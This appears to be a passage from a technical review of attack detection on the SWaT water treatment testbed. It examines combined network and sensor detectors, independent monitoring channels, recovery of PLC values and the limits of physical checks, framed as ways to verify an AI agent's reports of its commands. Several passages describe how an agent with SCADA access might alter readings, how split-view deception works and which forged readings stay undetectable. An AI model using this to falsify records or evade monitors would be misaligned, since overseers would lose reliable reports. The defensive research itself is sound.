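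Raising an alarm when either the network detector or the sensor detector did so increased recall to 0.96, from 0.78 with the network alone and 0.69 with the sensors alone. Precision fell to 0.88, from 0.94 with the network alone, because the sensor detector added its own false alarms. Canonico, Esposito and colleagues (2025) also conclude, in the related paper *An anomaly-based approach for cyber–physical threat detection using network and sensor data*, that different data sources help to recognise different kinds of attack. However, the recall and precision figures are based on only two types of attack in a four-hour recording. The released data had no labels, so the group wrote its own rules for what counted as an attack and published them in *Empowered Cyber–Physical Systems security using both network and physical data* (Canonico, Esposito and colleagues, 2025).

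| Study | SWaT data and split | Combined | One stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues | December 2015; trained on normal days, tested on attack days, threshold set on test data | F1 0.82, AUC 0.87 | Sensors: F1 0.71, AUC 0.79. Network: F1 0.68, AUC 0.75 |
| Kim and colleagues (2026) | December 2015; trained on normal data, separate periods for setting the threshold and testing | F1 0.917, AUC 0.980 | Combining recovered some missed detections |
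| Kim and colleagues (2025) | December 2015; attacks in the training, validation and test data | F1 0.89 as published | Sensors: F1 0.82. Network: F1 0.75 |
| Canonico and colleagues | Sensor model trained on 2015 data, network model on the first hour of December 2019; tested on December 2019 | F1 0.916, averaged over classes | Sensors: 0.708. Network: 0.832 |

The rows can't be ranked against one another. Kim and colleagues' F1 of 0.917 and Canonico and colleagues' 0.916 come from different recordings and different attacks. Canonico and colleagues' figure also averages the scores for normal data and attacks, and on attacks alone it is 0.867. Pinto and colleagues used the same 2015 release as the 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, but changed the labels and tested on a different portion of the attack days.

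The F1 scores in the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues can't be right as published. They report an F1 of 0.89 for the combined model, with a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.86. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it must lie between them, and these values give 0.82. The same calculation gives 0.71 for sensors alone and 0.65 for network traffic alone, so the combined model still has the highest F1, assuming the precision and recall are correct.

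Within each study, where the researchers held most conditions constant, adding network traffic raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.21, using the corrected figures for 2025. Kim and colleagues' 2026 study has the soundest procedure, because they fixed the threshold before they used the test data.

Adding network traffic to sensor data may not improve detection. *Trustworthy Equipment Monitoring via Cascaded Anomaly Detection and Thermal Localization* (2025) questions whether more data sources improve detection in industrial monitoring, though it studies equipment faults and thermal images. Pinto and colleagues cite a single-stream model that reached an F1 of 0.92 on SWaT without network traffic, compared with 0.82 for their own model, though the two were tested on different selections of attacks.

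### Do the models learn what commands do?

Beyond better detection, Pinto and colleagues want their model to learn "the direct, causal relationships between cyber commands and their physical manifestations", and they take its success on 24 attacks as a sign that it has learned the plant's physical laws. If that were true, the model would be very useful for checking an agent's report, since it could predict the physical effects of any command the agent claimed to have sent.

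The training doesn't support the claim. The model is trained to rebuild normal data, which only requires learning which values usually occur together. In normal operation, a low level in tank T101, an open valve MV101 and a positive flow at FIT101 repeatedly occur together. A model can use any one of them to help rebuild the others without representing that the open valve causes the flow and not the reverse. The same applies to the correlations in Kim and colleagues' 2026 model, because a correlation is the same in both directions and doesn't show which variable is the cause.

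The network input makes the claim even less likely. Its 24 features are device values decoded from the traffic. Pinto and colleagues dropped the function code, which could distinguish a read from a write, because it hardly varied in the data. The model therefore had no explicit record of commands from which to learn their effects. Many of the decoded values presumably describe the same quantities as the historian, so the two streams may not be separate evidence.

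Detecting attacks doesn't show whether a model has learned the physical laws or only the usual pattern, either. A forged reading breaks both, so either kind of model would flag it. Their results could differ when someone does something unusual but physically ordinary, such as opening a valve at a time when the program never does. A model of the physics would predict the resulting flow correctly, but a model of the usual pattern might raise an alarm even though every record was true, just as a rule taken from the controllers' program would.

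Researchers sometimes cite attention weights as evidence of what a model has learned. Koistinen and colleagues use them to examine which devices influence a detection, and compare these links with known dependencies in the plant. They also report that the developers of another detector, PCGAT, object that weights learned purely from data may not match the true physical relationships and can mislead operators.

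### Attacks with nothing to detect

Pinto and colleagues left out 15 attacks for several reasons. Five had no physical impact. Attack 4 targeted valve MV504, whose state is missing from the published data. Three attacks failed, and two had little or no effect. Another four targeted inactive chemical sensors, and malfunctions prevented the expected effects elsewhere in the plant.

These exclusions are sensible, but they make a large difference to the headline detection rate. The system detected 24 of the 26 selected attacks (92 per cent), which is 59 per cent of the 41 that iTrust launched. The exclusions also removed some of the cases in which network traffic might have helped most, because a command with no visible effect on the process may leave a trace only in the network record.

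Other researchers have counted detections of such attacks as successes. Pinto and colleagues describe a detector based on DenseNet, a neural network design in which each layer connects directly to the later ones, with a reported precision of 0.9997 and recall of 0.999. The reference they give for it is the paper that introduced the SWaT dataset, which seems to be a mistake. The detector had perfect recall on attack 4, although the data don't include the targeted valve, and very high scores on attacks 13, 14 and 29, which failed. It could have detected attack 4 through side effects on other devices, but perfect recall suggests that it was responding to something else that distinguished those minutes from the rest.

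Pinto and colleagues found that the chemical sensors AIT201 and AIT203, the pump P201 and the pressure sensor PIT502 behaved differently in the training and test periods, even though nobody attacked them directly. Some earlier researchers removed up to 22 sensors because of such differences. Pinto and colleagues kept them all, reasoning that an attacker could target any of them. They suspect that attacks elsewhere caused some of the differences.

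The start of the recording is also unusual. The first version of the normal data shows the level in tank T101 changing for 30 minutes with no flow in or out, because the plant was emptying the tank. iTrust later published a version without that half hour. Pinto and colleagues discarded the first six hours and then a further 98,200 seconds (about 27 hours), during which the slowest sensors settled. The labels add more noise because they mark when an attack began and ended but not how long the plant took to recover. An alarm during recovery therefore counts as false even if the water is still at the wrong level.

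### Full credit for a single alarm

An attack on SWaT lasts from a few minutes to several tens of minutes, so researchers have to decide how much of it a detector must flag. *Digital Twin Degradation* (2026), which tests a detector on SWaT and two other datasets, counts an attack as detected if at least one alarm falls within it. The argument for this rule is that operators need to know about the attack but don't need an alarm every second.

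The trouble is that a detector can do well under the rule by chance. Suppose a useless detector raises an alarm at random in each second with probability $p$. The probability that at least one alarm falls within an attack lasting $n$ seconds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 1 per cent and the attack lasts ten minutes, this probability is 99.8 per cent. The detector would appear to catch nearly every attack of that length without using any data from the plant. A count of detected attacks therefore means little without the false alarm rate.

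Real detectors tend to produce long alarms instead of scattered ones, and the long alarms cause a similar problem. *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection* (Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang, 2026) measured it on ProvICS, a dataset from a testbed with real control equipment and a simulated chemical reactor. One detector combined network traffic, physical measurements and activity logs from the supervisory computer and the controller. It caught 96.3 per cent of attack events when any overlap with an alarm counted as a detection, but 12.3 per cent when each alarm could count for only one event. The detector raised an average of 1.3 alarms per test, and the longest lasted 3.8 hours.

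Ozbek and colleagues accept that their strict rule is deliberately harsh, since one long alarm may be a reasonable response to a long campaign. But the same detector was in alarm for 93 to 95 per cent of the time when no labelled attack was under way, although they had set its threshold so that only 1.4 per cent of the normal calibration data would exceed it. Operators would soon ignore such an alarm.

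### Differences between recordings

In many datasets, the normal data and the attacks come from separate recordings. Ozbek and colleagues suspected that detectors learn to recognise the recording rather than the attack. To test this, they trained simple anomaly detectors on 52 hours of normal operation from the ProvICS dataset. They then applied the detectors to the part before the first attack in a separate 21-hour recording, which contains 32 attack actions. The detectors still distinguished this attack-free part from the normal recording, with an AUC between 0.944 and 0.998 for the three cyber sources (network traffic and two activity logs) and between 0.763 and 0.786 for the physical measurements.

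They then scored each detector in two ways. The attack windows stayed the same, but in one case they compared them with normal windows from the separate recording, and in the other with quiet periods from the attack recording itself. The difference is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{separate}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{same}}.$$

Every source had a higher AUC in the comparison with the separate recording than within the attack recording. Network traffic was the best single source in the comparison with the separate recording, and the physical measurements were the best within the attack recording. Combining the three cyber sources widened the gap between the two AUCs to as much as 0.54. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the detector with that gap scored at most 0.46 within the attack recording, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When sources share the same irrelevant differences between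 recordings, combining them strengthens the effect of those differences on the detector.

Adding the physical measurements to the cyber sources reduced the difference to about 0.23 and improved the score within the attack recording. So the combination helped rank attack windows above quiet ones, even though its alarms were useless at the chosen threshold.

This is the most important recent criticism of combined detectors, but it has limits. Most of the evidence comes from one testbed, and some of its attacks targeted the process directly, which may favour the physical measurements. The traffic data did not include the values inside the messages. Quiet periods in the attack recording may also contain after-effects of attacks, which would lower the scores there. When Ozbek and colleagues repeated the comparison on HAI, another industrial dataset, the differences ranged from −0.064 to 0.066,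 and for two of the four attack files the sign depended on which normal recording they used.

They did not test SWaT. Its 2015 release is less exposed to the problem than ProvICS because it is one continuous run and its attack days contain long normal stretches. Pinto and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues in their 2026 study, computed AUCs by comparing attack windows with normal windows from the same few days. Slow changes in the plant remain a concern. To watch for them, Koistinen and colleagues suggest using normal data to set the alarm threshold for a known false-alarm rate, in their case one in a thousand ten-second windows, or about one every three hours. If alarms then become steadily more frequent, the model probably no longer fits the plant, which an F1 score computed once on old data can't show.

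### Attacks that were not in the training data

A model trained on labelled attacks may recognise only those attacks. This problem could apply to the 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, because attacks made up about 5 per cent of its training data and 4.3 per cent of its test data. *Discovering anomalies in big data*, a 2023 review, describes experiments by Raman and colleagues on SWaT that compared supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, with unsupervised ones. The supervised models raised fewer false alarms but failed to identify new anomalies. The best compromise in those experiments was a model that predicted normal behaviour.

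Pinto and colleagues and Kim and colleagues (2026) both trained their models only on normal data, so every attack in their tests was new to the models. Their results are better evidence about detecting unfamiliar attacks than any score from a supervised model. Kim and colleagues used some labelled attacks to choose their threshold, but none of those attacks were in the test.

Ozbek and colleagues tested supervised models more strictly, training each one on earlier attack campaigns and testing it on a later one. The four campaigns ran in order: an aggressive first intrusion, slow activity, sabotage of the controller, and a long multi-stage attack. Models using the cyber sources again scored better when the normal data came from a separate recording than when it came from quiet periods in the attack recording, so training on labelled attacks had not stopped them from recognising which recording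 the data came from. Results for the physical measurements varied with the type of model and the campaign.

In all these tests, the attackers wanted to disrupt the plant or steal its data. None of the datasets includes a legitimate operator who takes a permitted action and then misreports it, so we can't directly estimate from the scores how often a combined detector would expose a false report.

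## Are the network record and the sensor record independent?

Comparing network traffic with sensor data only helps if a fault or an attack can change one record without changing the other. At SWaT, both records often get their values from the same PLC. If the PLC holds a false value, that value can appear in both the captured traffic and the historian, and the two records will agree.

A simple calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Let $A$ be the event that the network record is wrong about a valve, and $B$ the event that the sensor record is wrong about it. The probability that both are wrong is

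$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

Suppose each record is wrong 1 per cent of the time, and let $P(B \mid A)$ be the probability that the second record is wrong when the first is wrong. If the errors are unrelated, $P(B \mid A)$ is also 1 per cent, and both records are wrong in one case out of 10,000. If both copy the valve's state from one PLC and the errors come from that PLC, $P(B \mid A)$ is close to 1 and both are wrong in about one case out of 100, so the second record adds almost nothing as a check.

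An independent channel is a source of evidence that the actor being checked can't write to and that doesn't pass through the same device as the other evidence. A record's independence therefore depends on its route through the plant and on who has access along that route.

### The path from the sensor to the historian

A reading from the level sensor LIT101 travels through the stage's remote input/output (I/O) unit and the Level 0 ring to PLC1, which keeps it in memory until a new one replaces it. *Toward ‘verifying’ a Water Treatment System* (2017) reports that SWaT's PLCs choose their actions from both received and cached sensor values, and that different sensors may have different collection periods. A PLC's current value can therefore be slightly old.

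Published accounts differ on how data from the PLCs reaches the historian. Adepu and Mathur write that the PLCs send it through the SCADA workstation. In the traffic that Sheng and colleagues analysed, the historian server polls the six PLCs directly, five of them about every 0.3 seconds and the sixth every 0.05 seconds. The two accounts may describe the plant at different times.

An AI agent that controls the SCADA workstation may be able to alter sensor readings if they pass through it to reach the historian. If the historian polls the PLCs directly, the agent would need some other access to change the readings.

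On either route, the value comes from the PLC's memory. Sheng and colleagues built a program called PVParser that decodes process variables from network traffic. For 36 variables that changed during the recording, they compared the values in the polling replies with the historian's. PVParser correctly decoded 35 of them, meaning that it matched more than 95 per cent of the historian's entries for each one. On this path, the network record and the sensor record are two copies of the same numbers. A match is therefore no evidence that the PLC had the true value, though a mismatch would suggest that something had altered the value after it left the PLC.

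Protecting the historian doesn't solve this problem either. iTrust's BlockOps system uses a blockchain to reveal when someone changes or deletes stored plant data. It can show that a reading hasn't changed since the historian stored it, but it will also preserve a reading that was false when it arrived.

### Rules and traffic in the 2016 exercise

In July 2016, six teams carried out 18 successful attacks on SWaT in an exercise called the SWaT Security Showdown. Adepu and Mathur's detector, Water Defense (WD), tested its invariants inside the PLCs and caught ten of the attacks. Six of the eight it missed did not disturb the process while the organisers were watching. Excluding those six, WD caught 10 of 12. The other two targeted the backwash valve and the dosing pump, which its invariants didn't cover.

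WD had caught 33 of 37 attacks (89 per cent) in its developers' own tests, but it caught only 31 of 49 (63 per cent) across the 2016 exercise and another in 2017. Adepu and Mathur attribute the lower rate to the different kinds of attack used in the exercises, some of which they had never tried themselves.

A second detector in the 2016 exercise, HAMIDS, watched network traffic. Antonioli, Ghaeini and colleagues (2017), in *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security*, report that it had monitoring points on the Level 0 ring of every stage and on the Level 1 switch. These sent their data to a central computer that the attackers couldn't access directly. Antonioli and colleagues compare the two detectors on four attacks:

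| Type of attack | Rules in the PLCs | Network monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service against a PLC | Missed | Detected |
| Denial of service on the Level 1 network | Missed | Detected |
| False tank level | Detected | Detected |
| Change to chemical dosing from the HMI | Detected | Missed |

The rules missed the denial-of-service attacks because the water treatment continued normally. The network monitor missed the dosing change because an insider used the HMI to make it, and the traffic looked ordinary. Four examples are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the two detectors failed for unrelated reasons here, so combining them is worthwhile.

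The dosing case also resembles that of an AI agent with permission to use the HMI. The agent's commands would produce ordinary traffic too, whether or not it later reported them truthfully. One defending team complained that attackers shouldn't have been allowed to use the HMI, since an operator can do almost anything from there. Antonioli and colleagues replied that this exposes a weakness in products that trust anyone with operator privileges.

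### The same rules in two places

For the 2017 exercise, Adepu and Mathur also ran their invariants outside the PLCs. A separate program, WDH, read the plant's data from the historian and checked it against the same invariants that WD used. Five teams carried out 31 successful attacks. WD caught 21 and WDH caught 24.

| Target | Attacks | Caught by WD, in the PLCs | Caught by WDH, on historian data |
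|---|---|---|---|
| Valves, pumps, pressure, tank levels and dosing | 16 | 14 | 14 |
| Data in the historian | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Data in the HMI or SCADA system | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| PLC communications | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Remote I/O units | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 31 | 21 | 24 |

The whole difference between WD and WDH comes from three attacks on the historian's data. WDH detected them because it received false values that didn't fit the rest of the plant, while WD missed them because it went on reading correct values in the PLCs. Adepu and Mathur treat these attacks as outside WD's scope, which raises its detection rate from 68 per cent to 75 per cent (21 of 28). All 31 attacks were within WDH's scope, so its rate stays at 77 per cent.

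WDH caught everything that WD caught, but that result depends on which attacks the teams chose, so it doesn't show that the historian is the better place for a detector. WDH can't test a variable that the historian isn't configured to store, and it won't detect historian data that are false but consistent. Adepu and Mathur argue that such data would be hard to produce, because an attacker would have to falsify many linked readings at once.

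This argument is stronger for a single compromised PLC than for a compromised historian. The pump P101, the flow meter FIT201 and the tank that receives the water belong to three stages, each with its own PLC. One PLC can't falsify all of their readings at the source, but the historian stores them all. Adepu and Mathur recommend running both versions of the detector where possible.

Both versions missed all four attacks on the remote I/O units. The attacks interrupted or disturbed sensor readings for only a few seconds. During that time, the PLC's memory held the last values it had received, and both the control program and WD's rules kept using them. The historian got the same stale values from the PLC, so WDH couldn't detect the problem either. A read-back would have the same weakness if it returned a value from the PLC's memory.

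Adepu and Mathur expect that both versions would have caught a longer interruption. The simplified tank example supports this, since a frozen level reading took 20 seconds to trigger an alarm. The published results include a fifth attack, in which someone disconnected a cable between a remote I/O unit and a PLC. Adepu and Mathur count it as an attack on PLC communications, and both versions caught it. They don't explain why it turned out differently.

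The exercises don't provide a false alarm rate, because the judges recorded only successful attacks and nobody assessed the alarms that went off during failed attempts. Adepu and Mathur report no false alarms during normal operation after the 2017 exercise, but they don't count alarms from real faults as false, and the valve MV101 sometimes opened much more slowly than PLC1 was programmed for.

### Monitors with their own connection to the sensors

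A monitor can avoid a PLC's stale values if it has its own connection to the sensors. Adepu and Mathur describe such a monitor at SWaT, the Orthogonal Defense Mechanism, which "has direct access to sensors" and looks for abnormal behaviour in the process. They give no detection results for it.

It is also unclear exactly what this monitor was. Adepu and Mathur cite a paper about a detector called Argus, but iTrust describes Argus as reading the historian. Antonioli and colleagues use the same name for the rules inside the PLCs. If the monitor did read the historian, it would have received the same stale values as WDH.

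iTrust calls the directly wired devices in its DAD detector "intelligent checkers". The idea is older than the 2016 exercise. Sabaliauskaite and Mathur, in *Intelligent checkers to improve attack detection in cyber physical systems*, proposed devices that work independently of the plant's computers and raise an alarm when measurements break set limits. Communication is strictly one-way, from the checker to the control centre, so an intruder on the control network has no route for sending the checker a command. In *Design of intelligent checkers to enhance the security and safety of cyber physical systems*, they worked out where to place such devices in a water purification system.

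A later patent by Mathur, Adepu and colleagues (2018), *Defense System And Method Against Cyber-Physical Attacks*, gives the checking devices a larger role. They receive sensor data alongside the controllers and can also operate actuators to correct a problem. This may protect the plant better, but it makes the devices less useful as an independent check. A device that can move a valve could have caused the movement itself, so its commands would need checking too.

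Companies have proposed similar monitoring for other plants. Park, Robertson and colleagues (2019) patented a system, *Overlay cyber security networked system and method*, that starts with the analogue signals from the sensors and records events at several levels of the network. Control Global's *US critical infrastructure cyber security is backwards* reports that Israel's national water authority monitors the electrical characteristics of its process sensors. These sources show that people consider the approach practical, but they are a patent and a trade article, and there is little public evidence of how many attacks such monitors catch or how often they raise false alarms.

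The PLC and the monitor can also share a sensor even when they use separate wires. If both read LIT101, a fault in LIT101 gives both the same wrong level. Control Global's *Sensor monitoring technology can make critical infrastructures less attractive targets for ransomware* notes that process sensors lack authentication and security logs. It cites a review in which a modern wired pressure transmitter could not meet most of the requirements in an industrial security standard.

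One way to test a sensor is to examine the noise in its readings. iTrust's NoisePrint compares a sensor's residuals with the sensor's noise pattern from normal operation. Forged readings may have the wrong noise pattern even if their values are plausible.

A different instrument that responds to the same event gives better evidence, as the flow meter FIT101 does for the valve MV101. But at SWaT the flow reading and the valve state both pass through PLC1, so the two records share a device unless the monitor has its own connection to the meter or the valve.

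Checking the PLC itself is another option. iTrust's DNAttest copies a PLC's incoming messages to emulated versions of the same controller and compares their outputs with the real one's. iTrust demonstrated it on a power grid testbed. The comparison can expose a PLC whose program someone has altered. It is much less useful against a false sensor reading, because the emulated controllers receive that reading too and should respond the same way.

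### Recovering the values that controllers exchange

PVParser can't read the sensors directly, but it can recover values from the control-level messages that supervisory records leave out. These messages make up over 95 per cent of the SWaT messages that carry process variables, but PLCs send the same variables repeatedly, so the historian isn't missing 95 per cent of the variables.

PVParser needs a copy of the network traffic and the historian's records for the same period. It first looks for exchanges that repeat at regular intervals, using only each message's direction, length and operation code. At SWaT, 17 pairs of devices communicated periodically, but only the historian server consistently polled all six PLCs. PVParser then decodes the replies to these polls.

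A reply is a long run of bytes with no markers between values. In a 129-byte reply, each of the 128 gaps between neighbouring bytes may or may not be a boundary, which gives $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, ways to divide it. Many earlier methods decide the boundaries one at a time, in byte order. This is quick, but one early mistake can make all the later boundaries wrong too.

PVParser instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. It tries a boundary, divides the rest of the message at random and scores the result, then spends more time on choices that scored well. To keep the search manageable, it splits the message into sections and separates the bytes that changed during the recording from those that didn't. The score depends partly on whether the bytes decode to plausible values, such as decimal numbers within a realistic range for an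 industrial measurement.

Finally, the program works out what each value means by comparing every decoded series with the series in the historian. It compares how the values change over time, their distribution and their range. It might find, for example, that LIT101 is a four-byte decimal number starting at a particular position in PLC1's replies. PVParser correctly decoded 35 of the 36 SWaT variables, compared with 21 for the best of six earlier methods.

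Messages between PLCs are harder to test because SWaT has no official description of their contents. Two experts separately examined the traffic between PLC2 and the other five PLCs and agreed on 13 process variables. PVParser recovered 12 of them and missed the valve MV301, which didn't move during the recording. In the historian's traffic, it recovered only one of five variables that stayed constant. This makes reported actions harder to check, because PVParser may not have decoded a valve that seldom moves by the time an agent uses it.

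### When the two levels receive different values

The extra values are most useful against split-view deception, in which the supervisory level and the control level receive different values for the same variable. For example, a PLC may act on a false tank level while the historian stores a normal one. Operators who check only the supervisory records would see nothing wrong. The 2017 historian attacks also gave the two levels different values, but the PLCs had the correct ones.

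Sheng and colleagues tested whether recovered values help existing detectors in four scenarios. In two, a false sensor value or actuator state affects a PLC's decisions, and the historian shows the consequences. The other two are split-view versions, in which the historian shows a normal value for the variable under attack. The two detectors, PASAD and GeCo, look for abnormal behaviour in process variables. Each ran on historian data alone, then with the recovered values added, and then with a further check for disagreement between the two levels. The table gives the F1 scores.

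| Scenario | PASAD: historian only | PASAD: with recovered values | PASAD: with level check | GeCo: historian only | GeCo: with recovered values | GeCo: with level check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sensor value | 0.750 | 0.919 | 0.993 | 0.819 | 0.859 | 0.995 |
| False actuator state | 0.857 | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.858 | 0.878 | 0.878 |
| Split view, sensor | 0.154 | 0.930 | 0.992 | 0.777 | 0.880 | 1.000 |
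| Split view, actuator | 0.803 | 0.864 | 0.993 | 0.891 | 0.896 | 0.973 |

The recovered values improved both detectors in every scenario. PASAD improved most in the split-view attack on a sensor, where its average time to the first alarm also fell from 187 seconds to 4. GeCo did fairly well in the same scenario with historian data alone. Only the reading under attack looked normal, and the historian still showed the effects on a pump, a valve and a flow meter. A detector that used traffic patterns but not the values inside the messages had F1 scores between 0.43 and 0.59.

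The level check keeps every high-confidence alarm, but keeps a low-confidence alarm only if the two levels disagree. It can't raise an alarm, so these scores don't show how well disagreement between the levels would work as a test on its own. Waiting for the disagreement to appear also delayed some alarms by a few seconds, and one by as much as 13 seconds.

All the attacks in this test were artificial. Sheng and colleagues found no SWaT release with attack traffic and historian records aligned closely enough for their purpose, so they inserted attack values into recordings of normal operation. They made 20 versions of each scenario, all based on two attacks that affect the tank in stage 3. They also added the abnormal values to the control-level data, which guaranteed that a detector would have evidence to find. The results show that the recovered values can help, but the size of the improvement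 on a live plant could be quite different.

PVParser also works only on messages that recur often enough and keep the same layout, which rules out systems that report only changed values. Engineers would have to repeat the decoding after any update that alters the layout. Sheng and colleagues estimate that the method suits 13 of 18 widely used industrial protocols, provided the traffic isn't encrypted. Encryption makes it harder for an intruder to forge a message, but it also hides the values from monitors like PVParser.

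Even when the traffic is readable, the values recovered from it have already passed through a PLC. During the 2017 attacks on the remote I/O units, PVParser would presumably have recovered the same stale readings that the historian stored, because both would have come from the same PLC memory.

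## What can a physical check not detect?

A plant could avoid shared and stale values by giving its monitor separate instruments with their own wiring. Even then, some events would produce readings that could have occurred without them, and others would change the readings by less than the normal noise. A better detector couldn't identify these events because the readings don't contain the information it would need.

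### Readings that fit two histories

Control engineers often describe a plant with a linear model. Urbina and colleagues give its usual form:

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k + \varepsilon_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + D u_k + e_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the plant at step $k$, such as its levels and temperatures, and $u_k$ and $y_k$ are again the commands and the sensor readings. The matrix $A$ describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, $B$ how commands change it, and $C$ how the readings depend on it. $D$ describes any immediate effect of a command on a reading, and is zero in most physical systems. $\varepsilon_k$ represents random disturbances and $e_k$ represents sensor noise. In the tank balance, for example, the state is the water level, $A$ and $C$ are both 1, and the inflow and outflow take the place of the commands.

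Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a model of this kind to work out which attacks no detector could find. They add an unknown input, written $a$ here, that can change both the state and the readings. A leak, a failed pump and a forged reading all enter the model in this way. Let $y(x_0, a, t)$ be the readings at time $t$ if the plant starts in state $x_0$ and receives the input $a$. The attack is undetectable if there are two starting states $x_1$ and $x_2$ such that

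$$y(x_1, a, t) = y(x_2, 0, t) \quad \text{for all } t.$$

In other words, the readings could also have come from a plant that nobody attacked and that started in a different state.

The tank balance tests only changes in the level, so it cannot detect a sensor that is wrong by a constant amount. Suppose LIT101 has read 100 mm too high since the recording began, so that it reads 790 mm when the true level is 690 mm. Each litre of water changes the reading and the true level by the same amount, so the balance holds at every step. The readings would be the same if the sensor were accurate and the tank held 790 mm of water. To find the error, someone would have to measure the water another way or notice the pump running dry earlier than the readings predict.

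Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a monitor that only compares readings taken at the same moment can't detect any attack that changes only the plant's state, because the sensors then accurately measure a possible state. A monitor that also follows the readings over time is much harder to evade, but some attacks can still be undetectable, depending on which parts of the plant the attacker can alter and what the sensors measure. One of their examples is the theft of water from a reservoir in a simulated city network.

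These results assume an attacker who knows the plant's model and its exact state at all times. Few real attackers would know this much. Urbina and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which someone controls every sensor and actuator. The residuals can then stay at zero, apart from noise, whatever the plant is doing.

### False alarms and the deviation that stays hidden

Most missed events probably do affect the residual, but by too little to cross the threshold. Lowering the threshold to catch them brings more false alarms, and the false alarm rate alone doesn't tell operators how many to expect, because that also depends on how often the detector runs its test. At one test a second and a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the daily number is

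$$86{,}400 \times 0.001 = 86.4,$$

or one about every 17 minutes. If the plant suffers one attack a month and the detector raises one alarm for it, that alarm arrives among nearly 2,600 false ones. With one test a minute, the same rate would produce only 1.4 false alarms a day.

Urbina and colleagues compare detectors on two measures. The first is the expected time between false alarms, which they estimate by dividing the length of a recording without attacks by the number of alarms in it. The second is the largest deviation per unit of time that an attacker could cause without triggering an alarm. The usual detection rate doesn't help here, because an attacker who knows the threshold and stays below it is never detected. Of two detectors with the same time between false alarms, the better one allows less hidden deviation. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control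 Systems*, a NIST report, proposes the same trade-off for comparing earlier work. *A Survey of Physics-Based Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues, 2018) also reviews that work.

Urbina and colleagues measured this trade-off on a SWaT tank that stops filling when the level reading reaches 0.8 m and overflows at 1.1 m. A hidden error of more than 0.3 m in the reading is enough to spill water. In 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each, the stateless test allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that it produced many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented spills with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms, or about eight a day. They consider that rate tolerable, but their estimate is very rough because it comes from only eight hours of normal operation, equivalent to about three false alarms.

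A more accurate model also reduces the deviation an attacker can hide. In tests on SWaT's acid dosing with a detector that used a linear model, an undetected attack took less than three minutes to push the pH below 5, where the water starts to damage membranes and pipes. With the best nonlinear model, it took more than five minutes. None of the models could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely, so the better model mainly gave operators more time.

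Detectors that catch most faults in working equipment can also raise many false alarms. Ma, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiability-Aware, Cost-Aware Triage of Physical Faults and Measurement-Integrity Anomalies*, ran a set of detectors on data from real wind turbines. When any three consecutive alarms counted as a detection, the detectors flagged 43 of the 45 periods that led up to a fault, but also 73.8 per cent of healthy periods of the same length. When a detection required ten consecutive alarms, they flagged 37 of the 45 pre-fault periods and 50.2 per cent of the healthy ones.

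### Small, temporary and slow effects

Lowering the threshold would not help detect a command that changes nothing in the process, or the three attacks that the Fusion detector missed in 2022.

Physical faults can be nearly as hard to detect. Ma and colleagues tested a detector on the 21 standard faults of the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant used as a research benchmark. The detector raised an alarm at some point during every fault. On average, it did so in 81 per cent of the time windows it monitored, but for three of the faults the figures were 31, 10 and 3 per cent. A single check with this detector at a random moment during the last of these faults would almost always have found nothing wrong.

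A controller can also cancel the effect of an action. Urbina and colleagues simulated a power grid in which an attacker tampered with an actuator and pushed the frequency away from 60 Hz. One type of controller, which responds to the accumulated error as well as the current one, brought the frequency back to 60 Hz. An auditor who looked only at the later frequency readings would miss the disturbance, but the controller's commands would still show the correction.

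A sensor can't quickly confirm an action if the quantity it measures changes slowly. Suppose a pump adds ten litres of water a second to a reservoir with a base of 1,000 square metres. The level rises by 0.01 mm a second, so it takes more than eight minutes to rise by 5 mm. Until the rise is clearly larger than the sensor noise, the level reading can't confirm that the pump is running. The longer the wait, the more likely it is that rain, evaporation or another pump has also changed the level. A flow meter at the pump would respond much sooner.

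In *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021), Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues simulate an attack on a chemical reactor in which the level reading drifts very slowly away from the true level. The reactor overflows 34 hours after the attack begins, and the detector raises no alarm before the level crosses its safety limits. They accept that some learned detectors might catch this attack. But forged readings can evade learned detectors too.

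Azzam and colleagues respond by warning operators before there is any proof of an attack. Their program calculates whether someone could push the plant from its current state into a dangerous one without triggering the detector, and how close the plant may already be to danger. They compare a high score to a failed login, which is suspicious but doesn't prove an intrusion. After a warning, operators can save controller data that a later accident might destroy.

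### One effect, several causes

A physical check may not identify the cause of even an obvious effect. AICrit, for example, couldn't distinguish an open drain valve from a leak. If an agent had reported opening that drain, the falling level would have been consistent with its report even if the drain had stayed closed and a leak was the cause.

Pasqualetti and colleagues show that identifying the source of an attack is harder than detecting the attack. Suppose an attack on one sensor and an attack on another would produce exactly the same readings. In a linear model, subtracting one attack from the other gives an attack on both sensors that has no effect on the readings and so cannot be detected. A physical check is therefore guaranteed to identify any single attacked point only if the plant has no undetectable attacks on one or two points. For attacks on $k$ points, the plant must have no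 undetectable attacks on up to $2k$ points.

A physical check has the same difficulty telling an attack from an ordinary fault. Ma and colleagues showed this on the chemical benchmark and a simulated wind farm. For each plant, they made exact copies of the readings from 36 simulated attacks and labelled the copies as sensor faults. They relabelled a forged offset as a calibration error, replayed data as old values left in a buffer, and a blocked signal as a stuck sensor. A classifier's AUC for telling the attacks from their copies was 0.500, the same as guessing.

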